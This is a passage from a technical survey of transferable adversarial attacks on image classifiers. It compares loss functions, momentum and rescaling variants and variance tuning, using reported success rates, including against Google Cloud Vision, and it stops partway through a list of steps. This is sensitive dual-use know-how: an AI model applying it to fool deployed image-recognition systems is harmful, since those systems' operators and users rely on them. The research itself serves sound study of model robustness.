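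Their remedy was a loss whose gradient grows near the goal. They divide the logits by the sum of their absolute values to get a point $u$, represent the chosen label by a point $v$ with a value just under 1 for that label and 0 for the rest, and minimise the distance

$$d(u, v) = \mathrm{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u - v\|^2}{(1 - \|u\|^2)(1 - \|v\|^2)}\right)$$

The Poincaré-triplet loss has two terms. The first is the distance in the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic geometry in which distances grow without limit towards the surface. The second, the triplet loss, penalises the attack until the angle between the logits and the chosen label is smaller than the angle between the logits and the true label by a set margin.

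With 1,000 classes, the geometry may matter less than the idea suggests. If the chosen logit is 30 and the other 999 have an average magnitude of 1, the chosen label's entry in $u$ is only about 0.03, so the point sits near the centre of the ball, far from the region where distances grow. That would fit a later measurement by Zhao and colleagues, in which this loss hardly changed during an attack. Li and colleagues did measure a mild growth in the gradient, averaged over ten images. Their algorithm also leaves out the normalisation in the momentum step, so a growing gradient gives recent steps more weight. Gradient size can matter in the same way in any attack that adds up gradients of different sizes before taking the sign.

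Zhao and colleagues objected that the growing gradient makes the steps too large, so the attack overshoots. This explanation has the same problem as the one it replaces, because a sign step has a fixed length regardless of the gradient's size.

*S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to doubt that gradient size is decisive for transfer. It compares targeted attacks that alter the image in different ways before computing the gradient. Larger gradients often went with better transfer among settings of the same method, but the correlation across methods was weak.

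### Direction or rounding?

If the gradient's size doesn't matter, the losses still differ in two ways. The cross-entropy gradient subtracts a weighted average of the non-target classes' logit gradients, with most of the weight on the classes with the highest logits, while the logit loss gradient does not. The cross-entropy gradient can also become so small that the computer rounds it to zero or gets its sign wrong.

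In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues compare the logit loss with the C&W loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The C&W loss is the highest rival logit minus the chosen label's logit. In its simplest form, it pushes the chosen logit up and the top rival down with a constant strength of 1, so the push neither shrinks nor rounds to zero. It still did consistently worse than the logit loss, by a large margin, so a constant push is not all that matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes is unnecessary and interferes with raising the chosen logit.

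Zhang and colleagues tested a relative cross-entropy loss, which subtracts from the ordinary loss its average over all $K$ classes. For a targeted attack, the push becomes $1 - 1/K$ on the chosen label and $-1/K$ on every other label, whatever the logits are. In the three-class example, that is always +0.67 on fox and −0.33 on both cat and dog. This loss is nearly equivalent to the logit loss because, as Zhang and colleagues found, a network's logits almost always add up to about zero. If their sum can't change, the two losses have the same gradient on the image. Raising the chosen logit then lowers the others on average, but the logit loss doesn't single out the strongest rival.

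They tested the relative loss on both untargeted and targeted attacks, so their results also show which kind benefits from it. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ran untargeted attacks for 20 steps and targeted attacks for 200. The table gives success rates in percent. The "combined" attack adds momentum, input diversity and gradient smoothing to I-FGSM.

| Attack and victim | Targeted, cross-entropy | Targeted, relative loss | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, relative loss |
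|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, DenseNet-121 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| I-FGSM, VGG-16 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 76.4 | 78.5 |
| Combined, DenseNet-121 | 38.2 | 70.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Combined, VGG-16 | 26.5 | 59.8 | 98.4 | 98.5 |

The new direction nearly doubled or more than doubled the targeted rates and left the untargeted rates almost unchanged. The combined attack's untargeted rates had no room to rise, but plain I-FGSM's could have risen by about 25 points and rose by at most 2. The relative loss did push the true label much further down the victim's ranking, but the success rate doesn't measure that. For the combined targeted attack, the Poincaré-triplet loss fell in between, at 55.3% on DenseNet-121 and 37.2% on VGG-16. The I-FGSM rows suggest that a better loss achieves little in a targeted attack unless the attacker also alters the image before computing the gradient.

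In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tried many directions between these extremes by dividing all the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before computing the cross-entropy. This scales the gradient by $1/T$, which doesn't affect the sign step, but it also changes the shares $q_j$. A very low temperature puts all the weight on the top rival, as the C&W loss does, while a very high one spreads it evenly, which brings back the logit loss. The table shows targeted success rates on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps, in percent.

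| Surrogate | T = 0.5 | T = 1 (plain cross-entropy) | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 42.7 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 13.8 | 13.9 |

Spreading the weight helps a great deal on both surrogates. On ResNet-50 the best setting still gives the stronger rivals some extra weight, so pushing rivals down isn't harmful in itself, but concentrating on one or two of them seems to be. A plausible reason is that, once the surrogate classifies the image as a fox, the strongest remaining rivals are labels for things that resemble a fox. An attack that lowers those labels' logits also removes features they share with foxes, which another model may need to classify the image as a fox. Weng and colleagues found results consistent with this when they tracked 50 images built on ResNet-50.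 Under cross-entropy, the chosen label's lead over its rivals soon stopped growing, and then all the leading logits fell together. Under the logit loss, the chosen logit and its lead kept rising, and the rivals' logits rose too.

The temperature results don't rule out rounding, because a higher temperature also keeps $1 - p_t$ away from zero. A rough calculation suggests that rounding is a minor factor at $T = 1$. Weng and colleagues estimate that cross-entropy saturates at a lead of around 10. A single rival 10 logits behind has a probability of about 0.000045. Ordinary 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so rounding would change $1 - p_t$ by about 0.1%, and would make it zero only at a lead of about 17. At $T = 0.5$, that lead drops to about 8.5, so rounding could well have contributed to the poor results there. Zhao and colleagues also report that the C&W loss trailed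 cross-entropy only early in the run, which suggests that C&W overtook cross-entropy later. Direction alone doesn't predict that. Rerunning the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic, with nothing else changed, would show how much rounding contributes.

Rounding does matter in some white-box attacks. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses it separately for untargeted and targeted attacks, before and after each has succeeded. The formulas above indicate that rounding can harm an untargeted attack before it succeeds, while the network is still sure of the true label, and a targeted attack after it succeeds. Croce and Hein found the first of these failures. The second hardly matters for a white-box attack, since the image already fools the network as intended, but a transfer attack makes much of its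 useful progress after that point. Yu and colleagues tested their correction on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and did not measure transfer.

### Twenty steps or three hundred

Zhao and colleagues ran attacks with each of the three losses for 20, 100 and 300 steps, using momentum, input diversity and gradient smoothing throughout. The table shows the targeted success rates, in percent, of adversarial images generated using ResNet-50.

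| Victim | Steps | Cross-entropy | Poincaré-triplet loss | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 20 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 29.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100 | 39.4 | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 300 | 42.6 | 54.7 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | 20 | 17.3 | 18.8 | 24.0 |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 27.3 | 34.2 | 55.7 |
| VGG-16 | 300 | 30.4 | 34.4 | 62.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 20 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 100 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
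| Inception-v3 | 300 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

On DenseNet-121, the success rates of the three losses differ by at most 3 points after 20 steps and by up to 30 after 300. Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment, averaged five runs, and got nearly the same figures (42.7%, 54.8% and 71.8% after 300 steps). The surrogate matters as much as the loss. Images built on VGG-16 with the logit loss succeeded only 13.2% of the time on DenseNet-121, and those built on Inception-v3 succeeded 5.3% of the time.

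Zhao and colleagues used steps of 2 with a limit of 16, so a pixel can reach the limit in eight steps. The remaining steps revise which pixels go up and which go down, but don't allow a larger change to the image. With input diversity, the perturbation from a longer run also has to work on more altered copies of the image. Moving the image deeper into the surrogate's region for the chosen label should help as well, because the victim's region for that label can be much smaller.

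Untargeted attacks level off much sooner than targeted ones and can peak within ten steps when they use momentum. But ten small steps can be too few for plain I-FGSM. Zhang and colleagues found that its untargeted transfer improved with more steps and eventually passed that of single-step FGSM. They attributed FGSM's usual advantage at least partly to its larger total perturbation, so some of what looks like overfitting to the surrogate may come from stopping I-FGSM early.

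Before 2021, most targeted attacks copied the short runs of untargeted ones, typically 20 steps or fewer. Li and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.8, just enough to reach the limit of 16. They built images on five surrogate networks at once and tested them on a sixth. The average targeted success rate rose from 29.1% for input diversity with cross-entropy to 38.0% with the Poincaré-triplet loss. But the attacks hadn't finished, since even on the five surrogates together, the cross-entropy version reached the chosen label on only 81.2% of images.

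Zhao and colleagues repeated this kind of test with larger steps and longer runs. After 20 steps, the Poincaré-triplet loss had a higher success rate than cross-entropy (56.8% against 51.6%). After 100 steps, its rate was lower (84.4% against 87.7%), and the logit loss reached 88.1%. The losses differed so little by then because each victim resembled some of the surrogates in design, which made the task too easy. When no surrogate shared the victim's architecture, the logit loss again had a much higher success rate than the others.

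They also sent 100 of the images built on four surrogates to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. The chosen label was among the returned labels for 7 images with cross-entropy, 8 with the Poincaré-triplet loss and 18 with the logit loss. The true label was missing for 51, 44 and 51 images, respectively. Compared with cross-entropy, the logit loss more than doubled the targeted successes without causing more errors, although 100 images is a small sample. The Poincaré distance term can work against the untargeted goal. In Li and colleagues' own tests, using it alone produced more chosen labels but also left more images correctly classified, so they added the triplet term to counter this.

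### Correcting the logits

The best temperature differs between surrogates, and an attacker can't find it by testing on the victim. Weng and colleagues therefore also tried a margin correction, which divides the logits at each step by the gap between the two highest. The scaled gap is then always 1, so the chosen label's probability can't exceed 0.73. In the late stage of the fox example, the correction divides the logits by 5.2, which lowers fox's probability from 0.99 to 0.58 and evens out the pushes on the two rivals. Yu and colleagues describe the same formula as an earlier remedy for rounding errors in white-box attacks.

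With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the margin correction had a 76.5% success rate on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps, compared with 71.8% for the logit loss. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the rates were 14.5% and 13.9%. The margin correction needs no tuning, but it did badly on unlikely target labels. When the target was the label the model ranked last for the original picture, it succeeded on 23.0% of images, compared with 52.4% for the logit loss and 62.5% for cross-entropy with a temperature of 10.

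A third correction divides each logit by the lengths of the class's weight vector and the image's feature vector, so that the result depends only on the angle between them. Combined with a temperature of 5, it gave the best result for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, at 82.4%. The same combination reached only 2.3% when VGG-16 was the surrogate. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, trace such differences to how widely each network's logits are spread. Their correction accounts for both that spread and the top logit's lead over the average logit.

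These refinements matter less than the switch from plain cross-entropy to the logit loss. Weng and colleagues compared them using a stronger image transformation, which renders the image onto 3D objects. The average success rate over nine victim models was 53.4% for the logit loss, 55.5% for a temperature of 5, and 57.2% for the margin correction.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues used 300 steps for targeted attacks. The average success rates are 11.6% for the Poincaré-triplet loss, 14.8% for the logit loss and 14.5% for the logit corrections. Including the surrogate distorts these averages, because the Poincaré-triplet loss scores 100% on it and the other two score about 57%. Over the twelve other models, the averages are 4.3%, 11.2% and 11.0%, so the logit loss transfers more than twice as well as the Poincaré-triplet loss, a larger gap than the published averages suggest. The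 absolute rates are far below those of Zhao and colleagues, even on the same victim, VGG-16, where the rates are 22.8% and 62.7%. A surrogate success rate of 57% after 300 steps is also oddly low for a white-box attack, so the benchmark is more reliable for ranking the losses than for measuring how well they can work.

*S4ST* uses the margin-corrected cross-entropy and runs for up to 900 steps. It resizes the image in many random ways, and Liu, Peng and colleagues found that attacks with such strong alterations improve a lot when run beyond 300 steps.

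## Which goal do momentum and gradient rescaling help?

I-FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves a pixel value as far for an entry of 0.001 as for one of 0.5. Momentum and gradient rescaling both restore some of the lost information. Momentum adds up the gradients of several steps before taking the sign, while rescaling lets the size of an entry influence how far the pixel moves. Momentum clearly improves untargeted transfer but on its own does little for targeted transfer. Rescaling has improved both, mainly in attacks that don't use momentum.

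### Momentum and its variants

Suppose that over four steps the gradient at one pixel value is 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, and it ends where it started. The running sums of the gradients are 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. They are all positive, so an attack that follows the sign of the sum moves the value up four times. With steps of 1.6, the value ends 6.4 higher. (In a real attack the later gradients would also change, because the image takes a different path.)

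The momentum attack, MI, does this for every pixel value at once:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x'_k, y)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x'_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})\right\}$$

The sum $g$ starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values keeps steps with large gradients from dominating $g$. The targeted version replaces the true label with the target label and reverses the sign of the update, as in I-FGSM.

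The decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. With $\mu = 0.3$, the second sum in the example would be −0.05, and the value would move down at that step. Most attacks use $\mu = 1$, so old gradients do not fade.

The variants differ in where they compute the new gradient. NI, which uses Nesterov momentum from optimisation, computes it at the point where the accumulated momentum would carry the image, so the step can correct for changes in the gradient along the way. Another variant computes it at a point reached by following only the last gradient. Enhanced momentum (EMI) averages the gradients at several points along the direction of the previous step's average gradient.

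| Method | Where the attacker computes the new gradient |
|---|---|
| MI | At the current image, $x'_k$ |
| NI | At $x'_k + \alpha\mu\, g_k$ |
| Look-ahead by the last gradient | At $x'_k + \alpha\, \hat g_{k-1}$, where $\hat g_{k-1}$ is the gradient from the previous step alone |
| EMI | At $N$ points $x'_k + c_i\, \bar g_{k-1}$, where $\bar g_{k-1}$ is the previous average and the $c_i$ are evenly spaced numbers |

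NI's look-ahead has a noticeable effect when the attack divides each gradient by the mean of its absolute values, but not when it divides by their sum. With the sum, which covers 150,528 values, the look-ahead shifts a pixel value by an average of less than a ten-thousandth of one level out of 255, even at the tenth step. Dividing by the mean leaves the sign of $g$ unchanged but raises the average shift to about 1.6 levels at the first look-ahead.

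The abbreviation "PI" stands for two methods. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues use it for looking ahead along the last gradient. Wang and colleagues use it for the patch-wise attack, which redistributes the part of a step that would exceed the perturbation limit. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026) describe "PI" in *Season* as a patch-wise method in one place and a look-ahead method in another, so it is unclear which they tested.

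### Momentum in untargeted attacks

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran these attacks for ten steps with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent. The benchmark does not include look-ahead by the last gradient alone.

| Method | Average with the surrogate | Average over the 12 other models | VGG-16 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 21.7 | 36.5 | 15.7 |
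| MI | 38.3 | 33.1 | 57.9 | 28.1 |
| NI | 40.0 | 35.0 | 66.5 | 29.7 |
| EMI | 54.7 | 50.9 | 84.7 | 53.1 |

Momentum raises the average by more than half when the surrogate is excluded. NI adds only about 2 points to that. EMI adds much more, but part of its lead reflects extra computation, since it computes several gradients per step. Variance tuning, which also computes several gradients per step, has a similar average of 52.7%. GI-FGSM is an improvement that needs less computation. It takes a few large trial steps to fill the running sum before the attack proper begins, and averages 44.7%.

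Part of momentum's advantage probably comes from changing the image more. Cheng, Song and colleagues measured the overall length of perturbations from four surrogates in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021). With the same per-pixel limit and step size, the average was 20.8 for I-FGSM and 46.9 for momentum. I-FGSM's perturbations are shorter because its steps partly undo one another, as in the one-pixel example. If the measurements use pixel values from −1 to 1, the usual input scale for Inception networks, I-FGSM's steps hardly reinforce each other, because ten steps in unrelated directions would give a length of about 20.6 and ten identical steps would give 65.

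Momentum also finds a good perturbation in fewer steps, which favours it in a ten-step test. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks long enough to converge, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Momentum raised the untargeted success rate from 79.6% to 85.7% on DenseNet-121, from 72.7% to 78.1% on VGG-19 and from 43.6% to 55.8% on Inception-v3. These gains of 5 to 12 points are smaller than the gains of about 20 points on each of the three convolutional victims in the benchmark. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different images and partly different victims, but it suggests that I-FGSM partly catches up when it runs longer.

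The momentum attacks in this study reached their best untargeted transfer within ten steps, and running them longer sometimes made it worse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues call this overfitting and point out that earlier work missed it by stopping after a few steps. Transfer also fell as they increased the number of past gradients used in the look-ahead from 1 to 100. Using only the last gradient scored 92.1% on DenseNet-121 and 87.7% on VGG-19, compared with 87.2% and 82.7% for NI, which uses all past gradients.

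The decay factor may explain part of this. With a factor of 1, the newest gradient is one of 10 terms in the sum at step 10 and one of 300 at step 300. A pixel that has long moved in one direction will hardly change course, even if the latest gradients all point the other way. This resembles the "noise curing" that Li and colleagues described in targeted attacks.

### Momentum in targeted attacks

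Most strong targeted attacks combine momentum with input diversity and gradient smoothing, so their results don't show what momentum contributes. Gradient smoothing, also called the translation-invariant method, blurs the gradient to approximate averaging it over shifted copies of the image. Zhao, Liu and Larson added each of the three methods to I-FGSM separately. Input diversity alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference. Combining all three gave the best results.

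Their explanation is that momentum stabilises the update direction but does not bring it closer to the direction that leads to the chosen class on other models. Input diversity, by contrast, makes the gradients less specific to the surrogate.

This makes sense if the gradient has a part that other models share, a part specific to the surrogate, and a part that fluctuates from step to step. Adding up gradients cancels much of the fluctuating part, but it can't cancel the surrogate-specific part because every gradient in the sum comes from the same network. The surrogate-specific part probably harms targeted attacks more than untargeted ones.

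Zhao, Liu and Larson left momentum out of their tests with no limit on perturbation size, following earlier advice that it reduced transfer in that setting. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that targeted success with MI or NI stayed below 3% and fell when the attack ran too long.

But looking ahead by the last gradient eventually reached 9.4% on average in the same targeted test, which is still low but more than three times what MI or NI achieved. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues suggest that looking ahead makes the direction more accurate. This can't be the whole explanation, because NI also looks ahead and did no better than MI. One possibility, which nobody seems to have tested, is that the last gradient changes a lot between steps, so the attack keeps computing gradients at differently shifted copies of the image. That would be a mild form of input diversity. NI looks ahead along a slowly changing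 sum of gradients, so its shifts resemble one another.

### The 2017 competition

A momentum attack won both the untargeted and targeted tracks of the 2017 Google Brain competition, which looks like evidence against this account. The winning team, from Tsinghua University, included Dong and Liao, who led the original paper on momentum. Kurakin and colleagues report each attack's score as the share of images on which it achieved its goal, averaged over the defences that other teams submitted.

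| Track | Attacks submitted | Momentum attack | Second place | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 91 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.346 (FGSM) |
| Targeted | 65 | 0.402 | 0.369 | 0.200 (I-FGSM, apparently with 20 steps) |

The team won the targeted track by a larger margin than the untargeted one. Taken alone, these scores would suggest that momentum is at least as useful for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones.

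The team's description of its entries suggests otherwise. For the untargeted track, it ran ten momentum steps on eight networks at once, four of them trained on adversarial images. For the targeted track, it saw no transfer in its tests, so it directly attacked networks it expected other teams to use in their defences. It attacked two networks for 40 steps when the perturbation limit was below 8/255, and five networks for 20 steps otherwise. In both cases it gave a large weight to an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, which was also the organisers' best baseline defence.

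Much of the 0.402 therefore probably came from attacks that were close to white-box. Every targeted attack in the competition also scored zero against at least one defence, whereas the winning untargeted attack fooled every defence on at least 13.6% of images.

The targeted entry didn't use the standard momentum step either. The team divided each gradient by its standard deviation, added it to the running sum, rounded the sum to the nearest whole number and limited the result to between −2 and 2. Each pixel value could therefore stay the same or move one or two steps in either direction. The competition tested the rounding, the choice of networks and momentum together, so its results can't show which of them was responsible for the win in the targeted track. The entry is also an early example of gradient rescaling.

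### Enhanced momentum with a chosen label

EMI gives the largest untargeted gain of the momentum variants in the benchmark, so it is a harder test of the claim that stabilising the gradient does little for targeted attacks. In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) added EMI to a targeted attack that already combined momentum, input diversity, gradient smoothing and the logit loss. They ran 300 steps on ResNet-50. The table also includes their own method, self-universality, which makes the perturbation work on both the whole image and a random crop, and aligns the features of the two. The figures are targeted success rates in percent.

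| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attack | 71.8 | 62.8 | 9.6 |
| Combined attack with EMI | 71.0 | 64.6 | 5.0 |
| Combined attack with self-universality | 75.5 | 66.9 | 11.6 |
| Combined attack with both | 79.0 | 82.4 | 14.8 |

Adding EMI to the combined attack requires at least five times as many passes through the network, yet it made little difference on two victim models and nearly halved the success rate on the third. This result fits Zhao, Liu and Larson's explanation well.

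The last two rows fit it less well. Adding EMI to self-universality raised the success rate on all three victims, by 15.5 points on VGG-16. A steadier gradient can apparently help a targeted attack if something else has made that gradient less specific to the surrogate. Random crops also make the gradient noisier, which leaves more noise for EMI's averaging to remove. But input diversity should have had some of the same effect in the combined attack, where EMI did not help. One surrogate and three victims are too few to settle why.

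### What the sign discards

Rescaling starts from the observation that a sign step points in a different direction from the gradient. Cheng and colleagues give an example with two pixel values whose gradients are 0.5 and 0.1. The sign step moves both values equally, which is 33.7 degrees away from the gradient. With $D$ pixel values, the cosine of the angle is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{D}\,\|g\|_2}$$

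where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and $\|g\|_2$ is the ordinary length. It equals 1 only if all entries have the same size. If the entries followed a normal distribution, it would be about 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees.

The sign step is still the best step for a linear loss under a per-pixel limit. Cheng and colleagues instead compare steps of equal overall length, and among those the step along the gradient raises a linear loss the most. This comparison is sensible early in an attack, when most pixels are far from the limit, but less convincing later, when the limit stops the pixels with the largest gradients from moving further.

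Their Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods replace the sign with the gradient multiplied by a single number, so that every entry keeps its relative size. They set that number in two ways:

- The fixed-scale version makes the step as long overall as a sign step would be.
- The adaptive version sorts the entries by size and scales the gradient so that the $K$-th smallest entry moves its pixel by exactly one normal step. Larger entries move their pixels further.

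Cheng and colleagues used images with 268,203 pixel values and set $K$ to 120,000 for attacks on ordinary models, so about 55% of the values would move further than under a sign step. They chose $K$ by measuring success on the victim models, which a real attacker could not do, so the success rates for the adaptive version may be slightly too high.

The staircase method keeps the sign of each gradient entry but sorts the entries into intervals by size and gives each interval its own weight, so large entries get larger steps than small ones.

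The patch-wise attack instead restores the part of a step that clipping would discard. It takes enlarged sign steps. If each step is 16 levels and the limit is also 16, a pixel value that moves up twice would be 32 levels above its original value, and clipping would discard the last 16. The attack passes this excess on to the surrounding pixels, which then move in the same direction, so it tends to change whole patches instead of isolated pixels. Whether a pixel exceeds the limit still depends only on the signs of its gradients.

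### Rescaling in untargeted attacks

Across all their untargeted transfer tests, Cheng and colleagues report an average gain of 9.5 points from dropping the sign. The average hides a large difference between attacks with and without momentum. The table averages their results for ten-step attacks over 16 pairs of normally trained surrogates and victims. (The paper gives $K$ as 12,000 for the measurements of length and cosine, which looks like a misprint for 120,000.)

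| Attack | Length of the perturbation | Cosine with the gradient | Untargeted transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, with the sign | 20.8 | 0.61 | 27.7 |
| I-FGSM, fixed scale | 18.7 | 0.98 | 37.5 |
| I-FGSM, adaptive scale | 36.3 | 0.91 | 46.5 |
| Momentum, with the sign | 46.9 | 0.64 | 56.6 |
| Momentum, fixed scale | 35.7 | 0.82 | 55.4 |
| Momentum, adaptive scale | 50.2 | 0.59 | 60.0 |

The fixed-scale version of I-FGSM transfers about 10 points better than the ordinary version and uses a slightly smaller perturbation, so keeping the relative sizes helps in itself. The adaptive version adds another 9 points but nearly doubles the length of the perturbation. Ordinary momentum has a poor cosine similarity and a long perturbation, but it still transfers better than both.

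Rescaling adds at most about 3 points once an attack uses momentum. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to clipping. Accumulated gradients are large, so by the tenth step the limit cuts off 15% of the changes in the fixed-scale momentum attack, compared with 0.8% without momentum.

Momentum and rescaling probably also have partly the same effect. In the one-pixel example, steps proportional to the gradients 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.1 would also raise the pixel's value, because the two positive gradients are larger than the two negative ones. Momentum uses the same difference in size when it adds up the gradients, so an attack that already has momentum gains less from rescaling. In the strongest combination that Cheng and colleagues tried, which added input diversity, smoothing and scaled copies of the image to momentum, the adaptive version gained about 4 points on normally trained victims and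 1 point on adversarially trained ones.

The 2026 benchmark does not test the non-sign methods, but it tests several related ones. Wang and colleagues found an average of 31.4% for the staircase method, compared with 27.7% for I-FGSM. Two attacks that combine a form of momentum with a replacement for the sign step, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, scored 36.3% and 39.9%, close to the 38.3% for ordinary momentum. A third, SMI-FGRM, reached 53.9%, but it also averages gradients over nearby points, and variance tuning reached 52.7% without rescaling. The benchmark supports a modest gain from rescaling without momentum and almost none with it. It shows no gain from rescaling close to the 19 points that the adaptive version added to I-FGSM, though it might have if it had included that version.

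The patch-wise attack averaged 44.7%, well above momentum. It beat momentum by 17 points on VGG-16 and 20 on Inception-v3, but lost on three of the four vision transformers, by 7.5 points on Swin. Its largest advantage was against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image with a generative model, where it succeeded on 38.3% of images, compared with 13.3% for momentum and 19.1% for EMI. Changes that cover whole patches may be harder to remove than fine noise.

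### Rescaling in targeted attacks

Cheng and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on three networks at once, using 20 steps of 0.8 levels, and tested the images on a fourth. The next table gives percentages for the sign step and the adaptive version under both goals, averaged over all normally trained victims. The untargeted attacks used one surrogate and ten steps, so the difficulty of the two goals can't be compared directly.

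| Attack | Untargeted, sign | Untargeted, adaptive scale | Targeted, sign | Targeted, adaptive scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 46.5 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| Gradient smoothing | 26.9 | 47.0 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| Input diversity | 49.8 | 64.2 | 10.5 | 29.6 |

The targeted columns also give figures for the one-at-a-time test by Zhao, Liu and Larson, though without momentum. With ordinary sign steps, smoothing raised the targeted success rate by less than one percentage point, and input diversity raised it by about 10.

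Dropping the sign raised both the untargeted and targeted success rates in every row. In plain I-FGSM, the untargeted rate gained more points, but the targeted rate rose about tenfold. With input diversity, the targeted rate nearly tripled and gained more points than the untargeted rate (19 compared with 14). Momentum, by contrast, barely helps targeted attacks on its own. The direction of the step matters more when only one label counts as success, so a more accurate step plausibly helps a targeted attack more.

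Speed could also explain much of the targeted gain. Twenty steps of 0.8 are too few for a targeted attack to finish, and the adaptive version moves most pixels further per step. The sign version of the input-diversity attack was still behind after those 20 steps, reaching the chosen label on its own surrogates for about 92% of images, compared with about 99% for the adaptive version. The fixed-scale version, which doesn't take longer steps, raised the attack's targeted rate from 10.5% to 19.0%, so about half the gain doesn't depend on longer steps. A comparison over 300 steps would show how much of the gain remains.

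Momentum has a strange effect in the tests on adversarially trained victims. Cheng and colleagues attacked five networks together and tested the result on a sixth. The basic attack combined input diversity and smoothing. The figures are targeted success rates in percent, averaged over three victims.

| Step | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Fixed scale | 13.3 | 9.2 |
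| Adaptive scale | 17.1 | 7.1 |

With the sign, momentum doubled the success rate. With either form of rescaling, it reduced it. The doubling is a partial exception to the view that momentum does nothing for chosen labels, although it amounts to 3 points in a 20-step run. The other rows suggest that momentum helped because the sign had thrown away information, and that it got in the way once the attacker kept that information. (The abstract's larger gains for targeted attacks on defended models, 15.1 and 12.7 points, are white-box results. The gain in transfer from the adaptive version averaged 8.3 points.)

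The benchmark can't confirm or refute any of this, because it runs none of its gradient methods on targeted attacks.

### Splitting the gradient before accumulating it

Wang, Gao and Xu argue that the usual running sum mixes two kinds of information that should be kept separate. Convolutional networks rely more on local texture, and vision transformers more on overall shape. In their measurements, ResNet-50's gradient had 1.75 times as much energy in fine, high-frequency patterns as in coarse ones, while the ratio for a vision transformer was 0.88. An attack that follows ResNet-50's gradient therefore puts much of its perturbation into texture that a transformer may ignore.

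Their method, Season, changes the momentum step as follows:

1. It blurs the gradient to get a coarse part and subtracts this from the original to get a fine part.
2. It multiplies the fine part by 0.7 everywhere except in the 15% of pixels that matter least to the surrogate's loss on the original picture. These are mostly background.
3. It keeps a separate running sum for each part and takes a sign step along each.
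4. It removes from the fine perturbation whatever points along the coarse one, adds the two together and clips the result.

Wang, Gao and Xu added Season to eight existing untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on eight victim models. The average success rate rose by 6.6 points. Much of this came from gradient smoothing, which rose from 53.5% to 69.0%, and averaging over scaled copies of the image, which rose from 58.6% to 74.6%. Momentum gained 4.1 points, NI gained 1.4, and input diversity, already the strongest of the eight, gained 0.9. The large gain for smoothing makes sense because smoothing removes the fine patterns and Season amplifies what is left of them.

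The effects were smaller in a wider test, which used five convolutional surrogates and two perturbation limits but covered only momentum and input diversity. Changes ranged from −0.6 to +3.6 points, with average gains of about 1.8 points for momentum and 0.5 for input diversity. These gains may not come entirely from separating texture and shape, because Season takes a full sign step along each of its two sums. A pixel can therefore move up to about twice as far per step as in the original attack, and longer steps alone can improve a ten-step attack. Wang, Gao and Xu did not test Season on targeted attacks.

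## Do variance-based methods help targeted attacks as much as untargeted ones?

While momentum combines gradients from successive steps, variance-based methods compute gradients at several slightly altered copies of the current image at each step and use them to correct or replace the gradient at the image itself. This improves transfer to other models for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Untargeted attacks gain a great deal even in ten steps. Targeted attacks seem to gain somewhat less, and mainly in long runs that also alter the image in other ways. In such runs, variance tuning adds about 5 to 16 percentage points to the targeted success rate. In ten-step runs, most of these methods, used on their own, almost never make another model predict the chosen label.

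### Variance tuning step by step

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, define the gradient variance of an image as

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

Each $r_i$ is random noise that shifts every pixel value by up to 1.5 times the perturbation limit, or 24 levels for a limit of 16. The method uses $N = 20$ noisy copies. Calling $V$ a variance is a little misleading, because a statistical variance measures spread and is never negative, while $V$ is a difference between two gradients and can have either sign.

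Each step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
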